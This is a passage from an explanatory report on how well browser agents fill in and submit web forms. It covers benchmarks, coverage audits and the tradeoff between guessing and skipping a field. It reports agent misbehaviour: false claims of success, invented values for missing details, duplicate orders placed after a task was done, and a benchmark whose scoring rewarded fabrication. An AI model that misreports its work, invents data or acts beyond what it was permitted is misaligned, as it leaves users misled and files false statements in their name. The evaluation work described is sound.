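In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) studied Holo3, a model that works from screenshots and a text history of its recent actions. They gave it one main task on each of seven copied websites and reset the site before every attempt. A program read each site's database and its log of changes to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

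Holo3 failed all six attempts on six of the seven sites. In a five-step job application, it got stuck on the first step, typed the pay rate twice and left other fields empty. On a sales enquiry form, it put the email address in the notes field and left the merchant's name blank, so the site rejected the form. On a copy of LinkedIn, it pressed Send on an empty note because it wrongly treated the text as already typed.

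The exception was a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, where it ordered a logo correctly in four of six attempts. It failed the other times because it kept going after completing the order and placed extra ones. On the grant form, an agent with this fault might send Ines's application twice.

Sahu and Pandey then trained the model with corrections from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged whether a task was complete and what to do next. When the Fiverr order was finished, the trained model stopped 97% of the time. Training on very few examples also made it stop too early in some unfinished tasks, so Sahu and Pandey recommend that the second model confirm each stop.

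Correcting one mistake raised the completion rate only when there were no other obstacles. On LinkedIn, where the missing note was the only obstacle, training raised completions from 0 of 15 attempts to 8 of 20. On the sales enquiry form, a version trained to fill in the merchant's name still failed all five attempts because the form had other fields.

### Real websites and easier tests

The lowest recent scores come from tasks that span several live websites. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 420 tasks on 108 sites for *CAP*. The average task involves three sites and seven complex actions, such as setting a price slider. The researchers tested eight systems on 198 of the tasks, including five commercial browser agents, which they ran in late 2025. The commercial agent Manus did best, completing 8% of the tasks. Twelve computer science graduate students, given an hour per task, completed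 10% and usually failed because they missed one requirement in a long list.

Choosing a date range was among the hardest actions, with an average score of 11%. This score may understate how often agents set dates correctly. A judge model read the agent's final answer and checked the pages it cited, so an agent that set the dates correctly but left the result out of its answer could still lose the point. Xu and colleagues excluded sites that require a login and tasks with real side effects, such as purchases and emails, so *CAP* measures complicated browsing better than it measures submitting a form.

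On other tests, agents do much better. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* reports a 73.9% success rate for the company's largest model on WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 tasks that range from short interactions to long workflows. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), every model tested did well at reaching the end of a multi-page online survey. Some of the survey's questions had no right or wrong answer, so any valid answer was enough. Ines's grant form is a harder test because the agent has to enter her actual answers.

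The models tested in *UI-CUBE* and most of those in *CAP* date from 2025, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably score higher on both.

### How tests score a wrong submission

A completion rate shows how often an agent succeeded but not what it did when it failed. Suppose two agents handle six of the seven controls on the grant form correctly, but both leave the incorrect preset No under "Previously funded?". One presses Submit and reports success. The other stops and tells Ines that it doesn't know the answer. Both score zero on a pass-or-fail test, or 86% if each control earns equal credit, even though only the first sent the grants office a false statement.

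The main tests of whole tasks treat the two agents in much the same way:

| Test | Evidence | Partial credit | Wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Clicks, and values in the model's output | For each field | No separate penalty for a wrong value |
| *UI-CUBE* | State of the application, or a submitted data file | None | Both fail |
| Bedi and colleagues | State of the sites, with a judge model for free text | In the subtask score | Both fail, but some tasks require the agent to stop |
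| Xu and colleagues | The agent's answer and the pages it cites, read by a judge model | In a separate score | Tasks involve no consequential submissions |
| Sahu and Pandey | The site's database and log of changes | None | Both fail, though the authors describe the errors |

Partial credit can also change which agent looks best. In *CAP*, the browser agent Comet earned 48% partial credit, twice as much as any other commercial agent, but completed only 6% of the tasks. Partial credit suits a research report, where four correct paragraphs out of five are useful, but an application with the wrong dates may be worth less to the applicant than a blank one they can fill in themselves.

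Bedi and colleagues come closest to rewarding caution. In some of their tasks, the paperwork for a medical equipment order is missing or invalid, and the agent fails if it faxes the order instead of refusing. But in an ordinary task, an agent that submits a wrong form gets the same result as one that runs out of steps halfway.

*ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, includes two failures that a plain completion rate would also count as the same. In one, the strongest model worked through a long task but never made the final submission. In the other, an agent claimed success although its final request was malformed and the site had recorded no change. Neither agent changed anything on the site, but the second would leave its user believing that the site had received the form.

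An agent can also submit a form successfully without signalling that it has finished. In *WebPageBench*, the site's logs recorded 87 successes by Gemini in the OpenHands harness, but 18 of those runs ended without this signal. A user who took such a run for a failure might submit the form again.

The logs from such tests already contain enough information to report the shares of correct submissions, wrong submissions, unfinished tasks that the agent admitted, and false claims of success. This breakdown would distinguish between two agents that each complete 60% of their forms, if one sent wrong data in the remaining 40% and the other stopped and asked for help.

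### One success and repeated success

Results on whole tasks, like those on single controls, vary between runs because an agent may choose different actions and a page may load faster or slower. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often report results from a single run per task.

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The questions did not involve operating websites, but agents that work from screenshots depend on the same ability to read images.

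Researchers measure repeated success by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, all succeeded is:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs of a task in which every run succeeded, averaged over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task has a success rate of 80%. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, and all three succeeded in 56 of them, so its pass^3 on that task is 47%.

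Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, applied this measure to OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, some of them in a browser. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. A programmer can run an agent ten times and keep the version that passes a test, but Ines can't do that with her application, because every attempt that reaches Submit sends something to the grants office.

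They also ran three models three times on each task:

| Model | Average success | All three runs succeeded | Other two succeeded, given one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

The last column, the third divided by the second, gives the chance that an agent that has completed a task once will also complete it on the next two attempts. A GPT-5 agent that had completed a task once still had about a one-in-five chance of failing at least one of the next two attempts. An office that tests an agent once on its expense form and then uses it every week should expect some failures.

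For some purposes, an agent that always fails at a task is better than one that sometimes succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore defines outcome consistency as whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts the same task. If an agent can never set the dates in a form's calendar, users can learn to choose them themselves, but if it fails one time in ten, they have to check the dates every time.

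An agent's errors can also change between tests. When Sahu and Pandey retested Holo3 on the Fiverr order, it completed two of five attempts, down from four of six. This time it placed no extra orders, and all its failures were unfinished checkouts. Someone who had seen only the second test would not know to watch for duplicate orders.

Making a model less random does not always make it more reliable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set three smaller models to always choose their most likely output, two became more reliable and the third became less so. Small cosmetic changes to the computer's environment also lowered the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

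Clearer instructions helped all three of the larger models. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what a successful result required, GPT-5 completed 57.6% of them in all three runs, up from 45.4%. The researchers took the missing details from the programs that graded the tasks. An ordinary user does not have those programs, but Ines can still tell her agent that 9 May is the last day of her trip and that she received a grant from the fund in 2023.

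## Audits of control coverage

An audit of control coverage measures how often an agent cannot find or operate a form control, even with clear instructions. The auditor lists every control on a sample of real forms, has the agent attempt the forms, and counts how many of the listed controls the agent handled.

The audit counts controls at four levels. An agent has found a control if the control appears in its observations, and has recognised it if it can tell what the control asks for and how it works. It has operated the control if the form ends up storing the intended value, and has verified it if it has confirmed that value by reading it back. The auditor can test recognition by asking the agent to describe each control before using it. To test operation, the auditor needs the site's saved records or a test copy of the form, because the value on the screen may differ from the stored one.

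$$\text{coverage at a level} = \frac{\text{listed controls that reach the level}}{\text{all listed controls}}$$

Suppose a research fund's application has 20 controls:

| Level | Controls | Coverage | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 19 | 95% | The signature box is a canvas, which the agent's list omits |
| Recognised | 18 | 90% | The code labels the home-city field "Billing city" |
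| Operated | 17 | 85% | The agent leaves the budget slider €100 too low |
| Verified | 15 | 75% | The agent cannot read the stored place number of an autocomplete, or the text of an editor that the page copies into the form only at submission |

A company could advertise either 95% or 75% coverage from the same run, so a coverage figure means little unless the company states the level. The two controls that the agent operated but did not verify hold the right answers here, but the agent would not have detected wrong ones.

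### From controls to whole forms

Even high coverage per control can leave most forms unfinished. If an agent operates each control correctly with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it completes a form with *n* required controls with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 controls at 95%, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Coverage per control | 10 required controls | 20 required controls | 40 required controls |
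|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A small audit is not enough to tell these rows apart. If an agent operates 19 of 20 controls, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99%, an auditor would have to see the agent operate about 300 controls without a failure, and even this assumes that the results are independent.

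### One unsupported control, many blocked forms

They rarely are independent, because many sites build their forms from the same libraries and platforms. Imagine 100 forms with 20 required controls each, of which the agent fails on 100 controls in total. Its coverage is 95%, but the number of forms it completes depends on where the failures fall:

- If they fall at random, it completes about 36 forms.
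- If every form contains the same unsupported combobox, it completes none.
- If they are all in five forms built with an unusual library, it completes 95.

At 99% coverage there are only 20 failures, so the agent completes between 80 and 99 forms however they fall.

On the hiring platform Greenhouse, application forms that ask for a location use a single City combobox with autocomplete, according to *Greenhouse Job Application*, a guide from Browserless, a company that hosts browsers for automation. An agent that cannot set this combobox will have the same trouble with every employer whose form includes it.

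Developers also tend to add support one control at a time. Chrome Web Store's *Autofill Job Applications* lists the changes to a browser extension that uses saved answers to fill in forms on the hiring platforms Greenhouse and Workday. A release in December 2024 added Greenhouse's month-and-year field, its searchable dropdown and its repeating employment section. Each addition probably helped with many employers' forms. The extension could still fill in only one choice on dropdowns that accept several.

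An auditor who samples 50 employers' forms from one hiring platform learns mostly about that platform. The sample should include several platforms, and the results should show how many forms each unsupported type of control blocks. A developer can then start with the type that blocks the most forms, even if it makes up a tiny share of all controls.

### Choosing the denominator

The same agent can receive very different scores depending on what the auditor counts. Suppose an office uses three forms:

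| Form | Controls operated | Required controls operated | Uses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 900 |
| Visa application | 27 of 30 | 19 of 20 | 80 |
| Training request | 9 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 20 |

The 50 controls belong to ten types, and the agent fails on three calendars and a signature box. Its coverage is then:

| Denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| All controls | 46 of 50, or 92% |
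| Control types | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Required controls | 34 of 35, or 97% |
| Forms with every required control operated | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| The same forms, weighted by use | 920 of 1,000, or 92% |

Counting every control makes the agent's coverage look better, because most forms contain many text boxes and only a few calendars. Counting types of control shows a developer which ones are missing, and ComponentBench's 97 types could serve as a checklist. Weighting forms by use shows how often the office's staff could hand over a whole form, but it can give too little weight to rare forms with serious consequences. The visa application accounts for 8% of uses, but a mistake on it may do more harm than one on an expense claim.

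Counting every control for which the user has an answer is safer than counting only the required ones, because a site may mark too few controls as required. On the grant form, for example, the home city could be optional.

Sites don't always declare which fields are required. *SpiderSapien* (2026), a paper on a security scanner for web applications, explains that the HTML attributes describing a field's limits are optional, and that an error message may be the only sign of a rule. The message may not even be linked to the field that caused it. An auditor can look for required fields by leaving fields blank one at a time on a test copy of the site.

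### Listing what the agent misses

The auditor cannot take the list of controls from the agent. In the 20-control example, the agent's list omits the signature box, so an audit based on it would report that the agent found 19 of 19 controls.

A person can make a better list of a form's controls by working through the form without the agent. They scroll to the end, open every menu, press buttons such as "Add summary", try each answer that might reveal another field, and visit every page. For each control, they note the visible label, the type and whether the site requires it.

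A script can then show which of these controls the agent can detect. Search Engine Journal's *The accessibility tree is how AI agents read your site* recommends Playwright's ARIA snapshot, which returns almost the same text an agent using Playwright's tools receives. For each important action, the auditor checks that the snapshot contains an element with the right role and a clear name. Any control on the person's list without such an element is a likely gap.

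A script that searches the DOM can find controls that are missing from the snapshot. *I let an AI agent use my browser tool unsupervised* describes Charlotte, a browser tool whose search covered only the accessibility tree, so searches for custom elements on the page returned nothing. Its developer added an option to search the DOM directly and gave every match an identifier, so that an agent could click or drag it.

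Neither script covers the whole form if it runs only once. *SpiderSapien* points out that a scanner has to find every element and work out which ones a user can operate in the page's current state. Scanners that choose elements at random usually don't get far into an application. A form-auditing script should likewise list the controls again after every answer that changes the page.

Some platforms publish their own list of a form's fields. Greenhouse's public interface returns each question on a job form with its label, type, permitted values and a flag for whether it is required, as Browserless explains. This list does not depend on how the page looks or on what the agent detects. However, it counts data fields instead of visible controls, and the City combobox corresponds to three fields, which hold the place's name, latitude and longitude. The auditor has to count either fields or controls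 throughout.

Automated accessibility checks can also help, but they miss many problems. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* suggests using Lighthouse, Google's page-testing tool, to check that a page has a complete accessibility tree. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of checker with expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms. A rule-based script found 36% of the 78 problems the experts had reported. An AI model that examined the pages without operating them found 67%, and agents that operated the controls found 86%.

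The agents' advantage was clearest in keyboard problems, where they found nine of ten cases that both other methods had missed. But only 56% of the problems they reported matched the experts' findings, so a person has to check what they flag. The study covers barriers to people with disabilities, some of which would not stop a browser agent.

### What the published audits measured

No published study appears to have measured control coverage by sampling real forms and counting the controls that an agent found, recognised, operated and verified. The three closest attempts each measured something else, and all come from companies or developers with something to sell.

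*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes the most careful audit, by the web consultancy Merj. From November 2025, Merj ran several models repeatedly on 100 purpose-built tests and then on live pages. It recorded each agent's actions, whether the intended change occurred, and where the sequence broke. This comes close to measuring whether an agent operated a control.

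In one test, Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs, so a wrong label can reliably mislead at least one agent. The test does not measure how often real sites have such labels or how many other agents would make the mistake. An agent's pass rate on Merj's 100 tests also cannot be used as a measure of its coverage of ordinary forms, because Merj built the tests itself.

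Zecchini warns that the findings apply to particular versions, because a test that failed in December may pass today and a new model may fail in a new way. Zecchini also argues that benchmarks and automated "readiness" scanners cannot show whether agents can complete the important tasks on a company's own site. The argument is sound, although it also favours the kind of monitoring Merj has built.

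A developer's test on 20 production websites covers only the first two levels and involved no clicking or typing. In *We tested browser agents on 20 real websites*, osaka2077 marked the login forms, search bars, checkout buttons and menus on each site by hand, then compared these marks with what software detected. The software missed about 30% of login elements, 40% of shopping elements and half of the cookie banners.

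The overall result was an F1 score of 66%, which the post interprets as roughly one wrong or missed target in three. That reading is too simple. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of detections that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real elements that the software detects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Software that makes no false detections but misses half of the elements also scores about 66%. It would rarely choose a wrong target but would leave many controls untouched.

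The post doesn't attribute the scores to any particular agent. It promotes the developer's detection tool, and notes such as "Login at 93% confidence" resemble that tool's output, so the scores may describe the tool instead of the agents in the title. The tables cover only ten of the 20 sites, and these average 73%. If the overall score is a simple average over sites, the other ten averaged about 59%.

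*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026), written for Decodo, a company that sells proxy and web-scraping services, scores 45 tools on ten capabilities, including form filling. For each capability, a tool earns two points for a clear claim in its documentation, one for a partial claim and none if the documentation omits it. Decodo then tried the tools and deducted points where they fell short, but this changed only five totals. Fellou, for example, lost two points because it got stuck on complex layouts and sometimes looped.

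The scores therefore mainly measure how well companies document their products. Manus received 2 points out of 20, the joint lowest total, yet completed more tasks than any of the other seven systems in Xu and colleagues' test on live websites. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* nevertheless presented the scores as evidence of what agents can do.

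### Job applications, benefits and checkouts

Evidence on particular kinds of form comes mostly from pilots and single trials. For job applications, *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) says a tool that works on one site may fail on another because field labels differ and sections appear or change as the applicant answers. It gives no coverage figures for the autofill tools it describes. The staffing firm Integral Recruiting tried an agent on one application and found it "astonishingly accurate" at matching answers to fields. However, the agent had trouble with a partly hidden dropdown and a required date, and the tester had to make the résumé file for it.

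The best-described case involving government forms is a pilot in Riverside County, California. The public-services company Nava built an assistant that gathers a family's details from several databases and fills in benefit applications, which caseworkers complete and submit. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that the tool first scans the form and shows the caseworker what information is missing. The tool also flags each field it has filled and gives the source of the answer. Nava could get most of the data for a coverage audit by comparing those flags with a full list of the form's controls.

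TollBit compared ordinary online shops with versions it had designed for agents, using the same task, instructions and model. It describes automation on ordinary sites as brittle because the same instructions can succeed or fail on the same site depending on timing, layout shifts or small interface changes. TollBit has a commercial interest in the agent versions, so it has reason to stress the weaknesses of ordinary sites.

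The payments company Visa tested a different skill, choosing the right product. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that 22 agents bought a suitable television, laptop or hair appliance only about 57% of the time. To succeed, an agent had to question a simulated shopper who volunteered only some of the requirements. An agent could therefore operate every control in the checkout and still buy the wrong product.

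The shortage is partly due to practical problems. Li and colleagues built imitation forms because they considered tests on real platforms often impractical. An outsider who audits real job or benefit forms through to submission would have to send false applications and could not see what the employer or agency had stored. The owner of a form can avoid both problems by running agents on a test copy and comparing the saved records with the intended answers.

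## Skipping a control the agent does not recognise

Agents also work on forms that nobody has audited for controls an agent cannot handle. Suppose the grants office adds another control to Ines's form. The agent's list shows the new control as `combobox [ref=e24]`, with no name, and the screenshot shows an empty box beside "Ref. (if appl.)". The agent can guess a value, leave the box blank, ask Ines what belongs there, or stop and hand her the form.

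The agent may be unsure what answer a field needs or how to operate its control. It doesn't know what the office wants in the unnamed box, but Ines could tell it in one sentence. It may already know the dates for the calendar but be unable to get them into the form, so Ines would have to operate the calendar herself.

### The cost of a wrong value and the cost of a blank

Engineers faced a similar choice in the 1950s with machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, refusals and correct readings, so that a machine could refuse a character when the risk of misreading it was worse than a refusal. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for refusing and how the error and refusal rates depend on each other.

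El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined two measures for systems that can refuse. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is its average loss on those cases. If every error counts the same, the risk is the error rate among the answered cases. For a form:

$$\text{share filled} = \frac{\text{fields the agent fills}}{\text{all fields}} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{fields it fills wrongly}}{\text{fields it fills}}$$

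The share filled depends on which fields the agent attempts, whereas the control coverage in an audit depends on which controls it can handle. If the agent skips the fields it would probably get wrong, leaving more fields blank lowers both the share filled and the error rate.

For a single field, let *p* be the probability that the agent's value would be right. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong value and *S* the cost of a blank, and assume that a right value costs nothing. Filling the field then costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and skipping it costs *S*. Filling is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* < *S*, which means:

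$$p > 1 - \frac{S}{W}$$

If a wrong value is ten times as bad as a blank, the agent should fill the field only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong value is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and if the two are equally bad, the agent should always fill the field.

Let *A* be the loss from interrupting the user with a question. If Ines's answers are reliable, the agent should ask whenever *A* is smaller than both *S* and (1 − *p*)*W*. If *W* is ten times *S* and *A* is half of *S*, it should ask about every field it is less than 95% likely to get right.

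Few people could put numbers on *W* and *S*. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared Chow's cost-based approach with two others that don't require a penalty for refusing. One answers as many cases as possible without exceeding a maximum error rate, and the other minimises the error rate while answering a required share of cases. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy, answering when the expected loss is below some threshold. An office could therefore allow one wrong value in every 200 filled fields and derive the threshold from that.

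### Twelve fields, three of them doubtful

Suppose a form has 12 fields. The agent has a 99% chance of getting each of nine fields right and an 80% chance on each of the other three, and its errors are independent. If it fills in all 12, the chance that the whole form is correct is 0.99⁹ × 0.80³, or about 47%. If it skips the three doubtful fields, the chance that the other nine are all correct is 0.99⁹, or about 91%.

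| Policy | Share filled | Average number of wrong values | Forms with no wrong value | Forms complete and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill all 12 | 100% | 0.69 | 47% | 47% |
| Skip the three | 75% | 0.09 | 91% | 0% |
| Ask about the three | 100% | 0.09 | 91% | 91% |

The last row assumes that the user answers correctly and that the agent then enters the answers without error.

Filling the three doubtful fields does 3 × 0.2*W*, or 0.6*W*, of harm on average, and skipping them does 3*S*. Skipping is therefore better when a wrong value does more than five times as much harm as a blank.

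This threshold does not depend on the errors being independent. If the three doubtful fields were copies of one calendar that the agent either can or can't operate, filling everything would produce an entirely correct form 73% of the time instead of 47%. The threshold would stay the same because the average number of wrong values would not change.

It does depend on losses adding up field by field. Once Ines has to return to the form for one blank, filling in two more takes her little extra time. If three blanks together are only as bad as one, skipping is better when *W* is more than about 1.7 times *S*. But if a single wrong value ruins the whole application, further wrong values do no extra harm, and skipping is better only when a ruined application is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a blank.

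### Can the agent's confidence be trusted?

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. An agent is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time on the fields where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a wrong value is ten times as bad as a blank, and an agent is 95% confident about fields that it gets right 80% of the time. It will fill them all, with an average loss of 2*S* per field, compared with *S* if it had left them blank.

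Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is not the best one when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested the idea by having a program sort pixels in farmland images into five classes, including potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one when the program refused to classify up to 20% of the pixels. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to tune.

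On a form, the equivalent would be a separate confidence threshold for each type of control. An agent that is overconfident about sliders but not menus might need 98% confidence to set a slider and 90% to choose from a menu.

A developer could also ignore the model's stated confidence and use its past success rate on each type of control, but averages like those from Guan and colleagues' tests are too crude for this. If a wrong value were ten times as bad as a blank, an agent that relied on their 86.3% success rate for checkboxes and similar controls would skip every checkbox, even though it can often read back a given box to check whether it is ticked.

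The owner of a form can choose a better rule for when the agent should skip a control by running the agent on a test copy. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the statistical task of using a classifier and a sample of cases with known answers to find a rule for refusing that meets a target error rate with a chosen probability. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the guarantee from such methods covers only a single target chosen in advance. An owner who tries ten targets and keeps the one with the best results does not get the same guarantee.

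The owner should also check calibration on only the fields that the agent fills, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) does for classifiers at different levels of coverage. An agent can be calibrated over a whole form but overconfident about the fields it fills, if it is underconfident about the rest. No published test appears to have measured the calibration of current browser agents on form fields.

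### Controls that give the agent nothing to estimate

For the unnamed box on the grant form, the agent has no candidate value, so there is no *p* to compare with the threshold. Before giving up, it can read the help text near the box, or open the list, read the options and close it with Escape. If every option is the number of an earlier grant, the agent has learned what the box is for. After closing the list, it should check that browsing the options has not filled the box.

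An agent can partly replace a probability estimate by checking whether two ways of reading a control agree. For systems that must never make an error, El-Yaniv and Wiener proposed answering only when every hypothesis that fits the examples seen so far gives the same answer. They proved that no other error-free strategy answers more cases. An agent could similarly compare a control's name in the accessibility tree with its label in a screenshot. If the tree contains "Billing city" and the screen shows "Home city", the agent should ask the user.

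El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee does not apply to the agent, because it requires one of the hypotheses to be correct, and two readings of a page can both be wrong. Their results also show that a system allowed no errors may have to refuse every case, even with linear classifiers, a simple family that separates cases with a straight boundary.

When the agent knows the answer but not how the control works, it can make an attempt and read the result back. A match raises *p*. After two or three mismatches, the agent should skip the control. A failed attempt on the calendar can leave 4–8 May applied, so before moving on the agent should restore the earlier state or tell Ines which dates the form now holds.

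### What a skipped field sends

If the agent skips "Previously funded?", the form submits the preset No instead of a blank. The expected loss is then (1 − *q*)*W* instead of *S*, where *q* is the probability that the preset answer is right. The agent should change the answer if its own is more likely to be right (*p* > *q*). If it knows nothing about Ines's earlier grants, it can't estimate *p* or *q* well and should ask her.

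A truly blank field can also count as an answer. If the form had an optional box for other funding, the office might take an empty box to mean that Ines has none.

If the field is required, the site rejects the form without it, so skipping the field means stopping altogether. *S* then becomes the loss from an unfinished application, which on the day of the deadline can be almost as large as the loss from a wrong answer. At *S* = 0.8*W*, an agent following the rule would enter any value with more than a 20% chance of being right, and so would guess in a statement that Ines has declared to be true.

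*W* is easy to underestimate because some of the harm falls on the grants office and on other applicants. If the agent can reach Ines, it should ask her. Otherwise it should save the draft, if the site allows that. Entering "N/A", a zero or an arbitrary date to get past the check is still a guess, even if the agent means it as a placeholder. Recipients also treat gaps differently. A visa office may turn away an incomplete application that a grants office would accept.

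Whatever the agent skips, it has to say so, or the skip becomes a silent error. Its report should reach Ines before anyone presses Submit, and it should cover fields whose preset answers the agent could not confirm:

| Control | What the form holds now | Why the agent left it | What Ines can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box beside "Ref. (if appl.)" | Nothing | It doesn't know which reference the office wants | Enter a reference, or leave the box empty |
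| Travel dates | 4–8 May 2027 | Three attempts to set 9 May failed | Choose the dates and press Apply |
| Previously funded? | No, the preset answer | It doesn't know about earlier grants | Choose Yes or No |

A message such as "I filled in everything I could" would contain none of this. The agent should also report how many controls it found, because it cannot list the ones it missed. If the agent reports eight controls and Ines sees nine on the page, she knows to look for the other one.

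### When a person checks every field

There is a good case for filling more fields when someone reviews the form before submission. The reviewer can catch wrong values, and correcting one may take no longer than filling in a blank. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong values, and each correction costs *F*, the average cost of filling a field becomes:

$$(1-p)\,\bigl(cF + (1-c)W\bigr)$$

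Suppose again that a wrong value is ten times as bad as a blank, and that having to correct one is as bad as a blank. Without a review, the agent should fill a field when *p* is above 90%. The threshold falls to about 82% if the reviewer catches half of the wrong values, and to about 47% if the reviewer catches nine in ten.

So the argument depends on how carefully someone reviews the form. A reviewer is more likely to notice an empty box than a plausible wrong city, and may stop looking closely after seeing 50 correct fields in a row. An agent that fills doubtful fields should mark them and show where each value came from, as Nava's assistant for benefit applications does.

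*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* presents EZCollegeApp, a system for American high-school students that requires the student to act on every field. It never enters an answer or submits a form. It shows a suggestion beside the field, with a link to the source document, and the student copies the suggestion into the form or writes something else. The developers deliberately made this slower so that students stay involved and can edit each answer before it becomes part of the application. They also point out that applicants usually cannot correct an application after sending it.

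In the developers' evaluation, EZCollegeApp answered 80–85% of the questions, and 92% of its citations were relevant. Neither figure is an error rate, because the first includes any wrong answers and a wrong answer can still have a relevant citation. A student who copies every suggestion without reading it would lose the benefit of the design.

### Inventing an answer or asking for it

Language models tend to supply a plausible answer when they lack a real one, as agents in *UI-CUBE* did. This error is hard to catch by reading the form back, because the form holds what the agent meant to enter.

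WebTailBench, a set of web tasks from Microsoft, originally penalised agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even when they could continue only by making the details up. This encouraged agents to invent information. Microsoft's researchers changed the scoring for *Fara-1.5* so that stopping at such a page counts as success.

The same researchers had trained an earlier model, described in *Fara-7B* (2025), to stop and hand control back to the user at "critical points", where the agent should consult the user, for example because the next action is irreversible. To produce the training examples, one model operated the browser while another supervised it and forced it to stop at critical points.

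Fara-1.5 can also ask a question and then carry on. Its expected behaviour depends on whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, described the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. If a user asks it to sign them up for something and gives a name and an email address, it should fill those in, ask for anything else the form requires, and then ask for permission to submit. If the user has supplied everything and told it to submit, it should submit without pausing. A judge model compared each training example with the expected behaviour, and the researchers discarded examples in which the agent passed a critical point without approval.

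The largest version completed 72.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. On the revised WebTailBench, it reached the correct final result in 40.2% of tasks and scored 72.9% for its intermediate steps. A model trained to ask can therefore still do well on ordinary tasks.

These scores do not measure how well the model asks questions. No user was present during the tests, so the harness answered every question, needless or important, with the same message, which told the model to continue without inventing anything or passing a critical point. When the researchers reran their earlier test of critical points, all three sizes of Fara-1.5 stopped about as often as Fara-7B.

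FormFillBench measures the choice between filling and leaving blank directly, though on spreadsheets instead of websites. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, built it from 327 forms. In 200 of them, a written instruction supplies the answers, and fields without an answer should stay empty. Precision is the share of filled fields that should have been filled, and recall is the share of fields with an answer that the system filled. Neither measure considers whether the value is right, so low precision indicates invention and low recall indicates omission:

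| System | Precision | Recall | Fields entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, Gu and colleagues' own system | 96.5% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| A model given the form as HTML and an image | 95.9% | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| A model that edited the spreadsheet by writing code | 7.9% | 80.9% | 10.7% |

The last system filled fields almost indiscriminately, but the other two left out far more values than they invented. Systems may invent more values on web forms because, unlike a spreadsheet, a website blocks submission until the required fields are filled.

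In the other 127 forms, every field has an answer, which the system must find in about five supporting files. CRAFT filled 90.9% of these fields and got 66.5% of all fields right. The best competing system by this measure, built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, filled 50.8% and got 43.1% right. CRAFT was more accurate, but out of every 100 fields it got about 24 wrong and left 9 blank, while the other system got about 8 wrong and left 49 blank. CRAFT is therefore the better choice only if a wrong value is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a blank (*W* < 2.4*S*).

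## Submitting the form

Ines can still correct a wrong date on the grant form until the agent presses Submit. Submitting the form creates a record on the grants office's computers, and neither Ines nor the agent controls that record. The office may score it, forward it or count it as her only application for the year. The record includes her declaration, so any wrong answer becomes a false statement in her name.

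Submitting a search form usually changes nothing. Other forms save each page when the applicant presses Continue, so the office may hold a partial application before the applicant reaches the last page. Button labels are a poor guide to what a click will do, because "Confirm" can open a summary on one site and file the application on another.

### Forms that Anthropic's models sent

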